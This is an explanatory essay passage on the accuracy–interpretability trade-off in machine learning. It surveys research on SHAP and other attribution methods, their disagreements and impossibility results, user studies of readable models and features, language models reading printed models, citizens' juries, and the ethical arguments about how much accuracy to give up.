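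In the last column, the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output, although they predict the outcome almost as well as the GAM. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's lead over the GAM to interactions between features, which separate curves can't show. So the explanation leaves out what makes the black box more accurate. Users of the black box see an account of a somewhat different and less accurate model, whereas the GAM shows everything that goes into a prediction. The GAM had no terms for pairs of features, and adding some might have reduced the black box's lead.

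The ranking of the methods depends on how strongly the features are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up PDP curves gives the best possible summary that leaves out interactions. On artificial data with independent features, PDP did slightly better than SHAP every time, but SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets. One likely reason is that PDP evaluates the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a five-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms, and some models give erratic predictions for them.

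The researchers acknowledge that their test measures what a formula can extract from an explanation, so an explanation that spreads its content over forty features could score well and still be useless to a person. They also note that showing interactions can't raise an explanation's score. They left out one dataset on which PDP failed so badly for one black box that the failure dominated the averages, and they acknowledge that this removed evidence of how bad such failures can be.

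### When explanation methods disagree

Developers who apply several explanation methods to the same prediction often get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. They did not expect the scores to match, because different methods use different scales.

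The researchers turned these concerns into measures, such as how many top features two methods share and how many they put in the same position. For example, the rankings "age, temperature, blood pressure" and "temperature, age, heart rate" share two features but have none in the same position. The researchers compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature.

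On short news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions of the image or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement looked better on the COMPAS data, but that dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of the top five must share at least three.

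Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Conflicting explanations can all be right if they measure different things. Suppose a model's approval rate for loans rises with income up to 80,000 dollars and then stays flat. For an applicant who earns 150,000, a gradient method gives income a score of zero, because a small change in income would not affect her chance of approval. SHAP gives income a high score, because her chance is much better than that of an applicant with an average income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore argues that disagreement reveals a fault only if the methods compute the same quantity, with the same baseline (the case or cases used for comparison)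 and the same way of altering the input. Many reported disagreements do not meet this condition. Users can make sense of conflicting scores, however, only if someone tells them what each method measures.

Researchers have also tried to find or create agreement between explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where different explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus a training objective, which lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. But changing the training gives up the main attraction of post-hoc explanation, which is that the model can stay as it is. Agreement also doesn't guarantee fidelity, because methods that agree can all be wrong. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) makes this point, and treats strong disagreement as a warning to check further.

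### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

People often read a positive score for income as a sign that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and a gradient method called Integrated Gradients both have:

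- **Completeness.** The scores of all features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the score it would get if its curve were the whole model.

Suppose two loan models use only income. Both give an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars a 60 percent chance of approval, and both average 50 percent over all applicants. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference between her prediction and the average, so her income scores 0.10 under both models. But near 40,000 dollars, the chance of approval rises with income in model A and falls in model B. A small raise would therefore help her under model A and hurt her under model B, even though the scores are identical. Linearity allows the same construction with more features.

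The theorem considers a user who has to decide between two possible behaviours near a case, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Sensitivity is the probability that she recognises one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the same for the other, each for the model on which she does worst. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1. This result requires two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and users can infer how they behave from the scores.

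The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which aren't complete, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

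The researchers recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To learn whether a raise would help, one can enter higher incomes and look at the predictions. Questions that cover more features take more computation. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect with over 90 percent probability whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, provided its output can't change too abruptly.

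Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it lets a user rule out, with certainty, some of the ways the model might treat other cases. Whether it does depends on what she already knows about the model. If she knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, any finite number of SHAP explanations rules out nothing, because a deep enough tree can produce the same scores and behave in any way on the other cases. The scores become informative if she knows the tree's maximum depth. Likewise, a gradient is informative only if she knows a limit on how quickly the model's slope can change.

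Certainty is a demanding standard, since an explanation might make some of the model's behaviours much less likely without excluding any. Günther and colleagues leave this possibility to future research. Their results also suggest that publishing a limit on the model's complexity with each explanation would be a practical improvement, but a developer may have to simplify the black box to guarantee such a limit.

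### How simplicity, fidelity and stability constrain one another

An explanation that is much simpler than the model loses some fidelity, and rewarding simplicity for its own sake can make this worse. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to explanations and tested whether common quality scores detected the damage. Two scores that reward concentration on a few features were better for the noisy version about two times out of three, because noise tends to exaggerate some features at the expense of others.

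An explanation's fidelity to the model can conflict with its stability under retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the individual model, stable and complete, meaning free of ties. Suppose a lender's model relies more on income than on the ratio of debt to income, but the order reverses after retraining. A ranking without ties would have to change too to stay faithful, and so would not be stable. Only leaving the two features tied avoids the conflict. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

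One recommendation is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This gives a stable account of what such models tend to rely on, but it may not describe the particular model used to refuse someone a loan. That applicant needs an explanation of the model used in her case, even if retraining would change the explanation. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to learn about borrowers in general.

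A short explanation can also be less stable than a long one. If the third and fourth features on a list have almost equal scores, a tiny change can determine which of them appears in the top three. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8 percent they had none in common. In one comparison, a person's sex was among the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor could suspect discrimination in only one of them.

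Replacing the black box with a readable model resolves the conflict between simplicity and fidelity, because the model is its own explanation, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Caraker and colleagues found that the imbalance between two equally useful, correlated features is most extreme for the lasso, a linear model that stays short by setting many weights to zero. The lasso can give one feature all the weight and the other none. In a random forest, which isn't readable, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

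## What users understand, and how much accuracy people would give up

Developers usually decide which models count as readable without asking the people who will read them. The charts of the trade-off, for example, give each type of model a fixed position. If users disagree with those positions, a developer may give up accuracy for a model that users find no easier to understand. A few research groups have therefore measured explainability by showing models to people.

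### How users rate different types of model

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues asked medical students to rate explanations from five types of model. A hundred students saw models that predict heart disease from 13 features, and another 101 saw models that detect tumours in brain scans. For each model, the students saw a prediction with whatever picture that type of model can supply by itself, such as a tree diagram. They did not learn how accurate the models were. They rated each explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), and the table gives the median ratings.

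| Model | Heart disease: accuracy | Heart disease: rating | Brain scans: accuracy | Brain scans: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

Users' ratings fall into three groups instead of declining steadily as accuracy rises, so the trade-off is less gradual than the charts suggest. Trees and forests rate highest, followed by linear regression and the support vector machine, and then the neural network. A developer who replaced the linear regression with a tree would get a more accurate model that users also rate higher. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) found much the same in an earlier study with four datasets. For users, the trade-off also varied with the situation.

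There is reason for some caution about the accuracy figures. Linear regression is an odd choice for a yes-or-no question because it predicts a number. On the brain scans, it was less accurate than always answering "no tumour", which would be right 55 percent of the time. The heart data cover only 303 patients, and the neural network's lead over the tree there was not statistically significant.

The high rating for random forests is also questionable, since Breiman gave them an F for interpretability. Herm and colleagues suspect that the students liked the forest because they did not have to look at all 100 of its trees. The students were therefore rating a picture, which can be much simpler than the model. Similarly, the network got a low rating because it came with no explanation.

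In a second experiment, 98 people rated the brain-scan network with different post-hoc explanations. The median rating was 2 without an explanation and 3 with a map of the areas that matter to the network in general. It rose to 6 when the display highlighted the area behind the particular prediction or showed similar scans with their predictions. With either of these last two explanations, people rated the network higher than the other students had rated the tree, though its accuracy was still 89 percent.

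A highlighted area seems to remove the trade-off on these numbers, but Herm and colleagues say they measured how people perceive explanations and did not test whether people understood the model or worked better. The chess learners described earlier were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, so a rating of 6 is weak evidence that people learned anything.

### What users can work out from a model

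Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, gave people tasks with right and wrong answers, based on two public policy problems. In the first, a school can tutor a quarter of its students and wants to know who is likely to fail. In the second, a county can inspect a quarter of its houses for tax purposes and wants to know which would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first problem and 168 who worked in real estate for the second.

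Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP scores. All participants also saw how important each feature was to the model overall. They predicted the model's output for one student or house, named the model's most important feature, and reported how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

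On average, people did about equally well on both tasks with the interpretable models and the black boxes. They found the interpretable models more confusing, and those who worked in real estate also felt they understood these models less.

These averages hide differences between the individual models. In the housing survey, people who saw the forest without SHAP scores were significantly worse at predicting its answers than people who saw the tree. People who saw the forest with SHAP scores did slightly, but not significantly, better than the tree group. So in that survey, people predicted the black box as well as the readable models only when they also had an explanation. In the education survey, people did best with the forest and no SHAP scores, but not significantly better than with the tree.

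People had the most trouble naming the most important feature when they saw the tree, which the medical students liked best. In the housing survey, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression named the same feature, the grade of the house. The 76 who saw the tree mostly split between three features, which got 30, 24 and 20 votes. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although the instructions told them how important each feature was. The top feature may not be the most important, because another feature may appear in many lower branches and affect more predictions in total.

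Bell and colleagues suggest that too much information confuses users. People said they were confused about a third of the time, and those who did were worse at predicting the model's answers. This was not true of the forest without SHAP scores, which gave people less to look at, but that comparison rests on only 14 confused people in the education survey. The researchers add that users may understand what a system does without knowing how it works, as most people do with a television.

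Finding the most important feature was easy because the display already indicated how important each one was, so participants could do it without understanding the model. The prediction task was crude because each participant predicted only one answer per model, with two options, so about half of those who guessed would have been right.

In both settings, the best black box was right 89 percent of the time and the best interpretable model 88 percent. The gap was larger for the houses the models ranked highest, which are the ones the county would inspect. Among those houses, 85 percent of XGBoost's picks were above the threshold, compared with 78 percent of the decision tree's. Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable model. However, the people surveyed never saw XGBoost, and the forest they did see scored 78 percent, the same as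 the tree.

### When only the presentation of a model changes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) changed only what people saw of a model. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible ("clear") or hidden ("black box"). The two-feature and eight-feature models gave identical predictions for nearly all the apartments.

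In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those who had a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. This yields two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

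For ordinary apartments, participants usually did well to stay close to the model's prediction, because the model was generally more accurate than they were. But a good judge would deviate a lot on the last two, unusual apartments, where the model's predictions were much too high. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction for this apartment was $700,000 higher than for the same space with one bathroom.

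People who saw the clear model with two features were the best at guessing its predictions, so by this measure it was the most simulatable. But they did not follow it significantly more closely on the ordinary apartments. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes on the unusual apartments less than people who saw a black box did.

The other three experiments help to explain this result:

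- The second used prices typical of the whole United States, and the results were nearly the same.
- In the third, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model. The clear model no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes.
- In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction. The clear model again made people worse at correcting mistakes, unless a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

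People may have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction, but that can't fully explain the problem, because it also appeared in the fourth experiment, where people made no such guess. The researchers think the visible weights distracted people from noticing the strange apartment. This fits a later analysis of the first two experiments, in which people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and also gave the least accurate price estimates.

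The remedies are easy to apply and also work with a black box. A hospital can ask doctors to write down their own estimate before seeing the model's, or have software flag patients who are unlike those in the training data.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) also found that complete information is not always the most useful. People drew more accurate conclusions from a display of feature importance than from the model's architecture, even though the architecture describes the model completely. Seeing the architecture first did not help them with later explanations.

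In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz warn against concluding from such experiments that interpretability is useless. The participants are usually not experts, nothing depends on their answers, and they have never used the model before. Someone who works with the same eight weights every day may stop feeling overwhelmed by them. These objections are reasonable, but expertise may not be enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted and misused the displays from a GAM and SHAP. Only a long trial with professionals could show whether practice solves the problem.

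### Readable features

Anyone can understand a feature like a third bathroom, but the features in other models are often less familiar. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her "income" and "character" were too low. She knows what income is, but "character" could mean almost anything, and it would be as obscure in a two-line rule as in a neural network.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for measuring how well users understand a model's input features, developed with 1,440 participants in the main data collection. It has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. Some concern what the feature means and how it is measured, and others concern why it might help predict the outcome. Each feature's score is the average answer from a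 particular group of users, so a blood value may score high with doctors and low with patients. The questionnaire records how well people think they understand a feature, which may be better than they really do.

A developer can use the scores to choose features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Explanations* on two datasets, one about customers who leave a telecommunications company and one about recognising smokers from body measurements. They took the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five that people had rated easiest to understand, whereas the usual method would keep the five most useful. They report that the models still classified well and that the explanations look easier to understand, but they have not yet tested the explanations on users.

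This method loses little accuracy when features overlap. If an obscure laboratory value and a familiar one contain almost the same information, the developer can drop the obscure one. But dropping a value that contains information about the patient found in no other feature makes the model worse, however good the developer is at fitting models. The loss of accuracy from using readable features therefore depends on the data, much as it does with readable models.

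The medical students' ratings are consistent with this. They rated the decision tree 6 when it used facts about patients and 4 when it used the pixels of a brain scan. Different students gave the two ratings, but one would expect this drop if a tree is only as readable as the questions in it.

### When the reader is a language model

AI agents now do a growing share of data analysis, so the reader of a model may be another model. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues measured how well a language model can read other models. They fitted each model to artificial data, printed it as text, and gave only the text to GPT-4o with a question that has a checkable answer. One printed model was

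y = 2.98 × x₀ + 1.97 × x₁ + 0.03 × x₂ + 0.01

If x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0, the prediction is 5.97. GPT-4o passed three of the four tests shown for this model. It failed to find the value of x₀ that gives a prediction of 8.50, although this takes only a subtraction and a division. The 200 tests cover matters such as which features count, what the model predicts for a case and how changing one feature affects the prediction. A model's score is the share of tests that its reader, here GPT-4o, passes.

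Existing models showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and readability. The researchers ranked models by their prediction errors on 65 datasets, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, ranked 0.16, but the reader passed only 17 percent of the tests on it. The reader passed 69 percent of the tests on ordinary linear regression, but the most readable existing models ranked between 0.60 and 0.82.

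Singh and colleagues then had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex repeatedly rewrite a model's code, keeping a record of what improved accuracy and readability. The agents produced 467 models. One had a rank of 0.19, close to TabPFN's. The reader of that model passed 71 percent of the tests, most of which the agents had not seen during the search. So for this kind of reader, much of the apparent trade-off arose because nobody had designed models for both aims at once.

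Four AI agents that could use the new models scored 8 to 73 percent higher on a benchmark of complete data analyses, although GPT-4o also did the scoring there. The ranks don't show how large the differences in error are, and the researchers cut each dataset to at most 1,000 records.

A readability score depends on the reader as well as the model. No people took part, so the results don't show that a doctor could read these models, and a person may lose focus over two hundred lines of thresholds in a way a language model doesn't. But GPT-4o is old, and a newer language model might read even the existing models better.

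### How much accuracy the public would give up

Even a perfect measure of how well people understand an AI system would not show how much accuracy they would give up for that understanding. Researchers in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, held two citizens' juries on this question. According to HeRC, a health research centre in the city, they asked whether people should always get an explanation of AI decisions that affect their lives, even if the decisions become less accurate.

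van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the results. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to represent the general public, and met for five days. The jurors considered three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, and voted for one of them in each of four scenarios. In the two healthcare scenarios they favoured accuracy. In the two others they thought explanations at least as important.

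The difference may come from what people can do with an explanation. A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis even if nobody can tell her how the system reached it. A job applicant who wants to contest a rejection or do better next time needs to know why she was rejected.

Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate what share of the British public would agree with them. But they had five days to learn about the subject and discuss it, which makes their votes more informative than quick answers to a survey. The main limit is that the jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation because the researchers had designed the three systems that way. Their votes show what people would give up if they had to choose, but don't establish whether the choice is necessary.

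### The ethical arguments and the size of the gap

Two quantities help to compare the ethical arguments. Let g be the gap, the accuracy of the best black box minus that of the best readable model for the same task. Let t be the tolerable loss, the most accuracy that people should give up for a readable model in that use. Then a hospital should choose the readable model if

g ≤ t

The juries considered how much accuracy people would give up for explainability, while comparisons of models on the same data measure how much accuracy an explainable model actually loses. People who seem to disagree about ethics often disagree only about the size of that loss.

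The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. Grote and Buchholz quote him as saying that the most powerful methods gain their accuracy by giving up access to the knowledge inside the machine, so he assumes that g is well above zero. He also thinks t should be small, because medicine often relies on effective treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and on this view a hospital should ask for the same kind of evidence about an AI system.

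The evidence for aspirin comes from giving it to patients and seeing what happens. A test score doesn't show how patients would fare, since using the most accurate pneumonia model would have meant sending asthmatic patients home. London's comparison with aspirin therefore supports black boxes that have done well in clinical trials, not those that only have a high AUC, and it gives no reason to prefer a black box where g is zero.

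Rudin assumes that g is usually close to zero for high-stakes decisions with meaningful features, and she calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. If she is right about a task, t hardly matters, because even someone who would not give up any accuracy can choose the readable model. In the study described by INSEAD Knowledge, her assumption held for almost 70 percent of the datasets. For the rest, her argument depends on how large t is. Each percentage point of accuracy given up means 100 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 patients, so anyone recommending the readable model has to explain what the hospital gets in exchange.

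Lipton argues that people who would give up accuracy for transparency should first make sure they have a good reason, and are not just giving in to an institution's prejudice against unfamiliar methods. He also points out that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system that matches people at complex tasks, and that people are not transparent in this sense either. He assumes here that g can be large, at least for complex tasks. His argument doesn't determine t, but it suggests a way to do so. If the purpose of a readable model is to help doctors catch its mistakes, the hospital should test whether they catch more of them. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights caught fewer of its mistakes than people who couldn't.

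Grote and Buchholz think that in some cases there is no trade-off to settle. According to a common view in philosophy, developers can't choose between accuracy and interpretability without a moral judgement about which errors are worse. Grote and Buchholz reply that a real trade-off requires two conditions. It must be impossible to have both, and the choice must be hard, with each option better in some respects and neither better overall. If either condition fails, the moral dilemma disappears.

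The first condition fails when g is zero. Grote and Buchholz's example is Rudin's rule for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, which uses only age and the number of past crimes and is as accurate as the secret COMPAS model. The second condition fails when one aim is clearly more important. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gives scientists hypotheses that they can check by experiment, so they can use the most accurate version. In time, researchers may learn which parts of a complex model matter and build a simpler one that is about as accurate, though Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that nobody has tried this with AlphaFold.

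This works well for the examples at either end, but less well for those in between. For breast X-rays, Grote and Buchholz recommend a prototype network whose accuracy "comes close to the state of the art". If "close" means that it misses one more cancer in every thousand patients, the hospital must make a moral judgement about whether the explanations justify that. Deciding that prediction is the only purpose can also be a moral judgement. That decision is harmless in work on proteins, but a defendant may not agree that the court's only aim is to predict his behaviour.

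*Disciplining Deliberation* also objects to the usual inference that the values behind accuracy and interpretability conflict whenever g is above zero. In medicine, for example, people care about accuracy because they care about patients' health, and a slightly less accurate model may serve patients better if doctors can correct it. The values do conflict if an explanation brings no such benefit but the patient still wants one.

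Some reasons for wanting an explanation have little to do with accuracy. A rejected job applicant may have a right to know why, even if the explanation would not improve any decisions. Anyone who accepts this right will set t high for hiring and perhaps low for reading X-rays, as the jurors did.

Two hospitals might both be willing to give up one percentage point of accuracy for a readable model, and still choose differently because one believes the accuracy gap, g, is zero and the other believes it is five points. This disagreement is factual, so each hospital can resolve it by training both kinds of model on its own records and measuring the gap.
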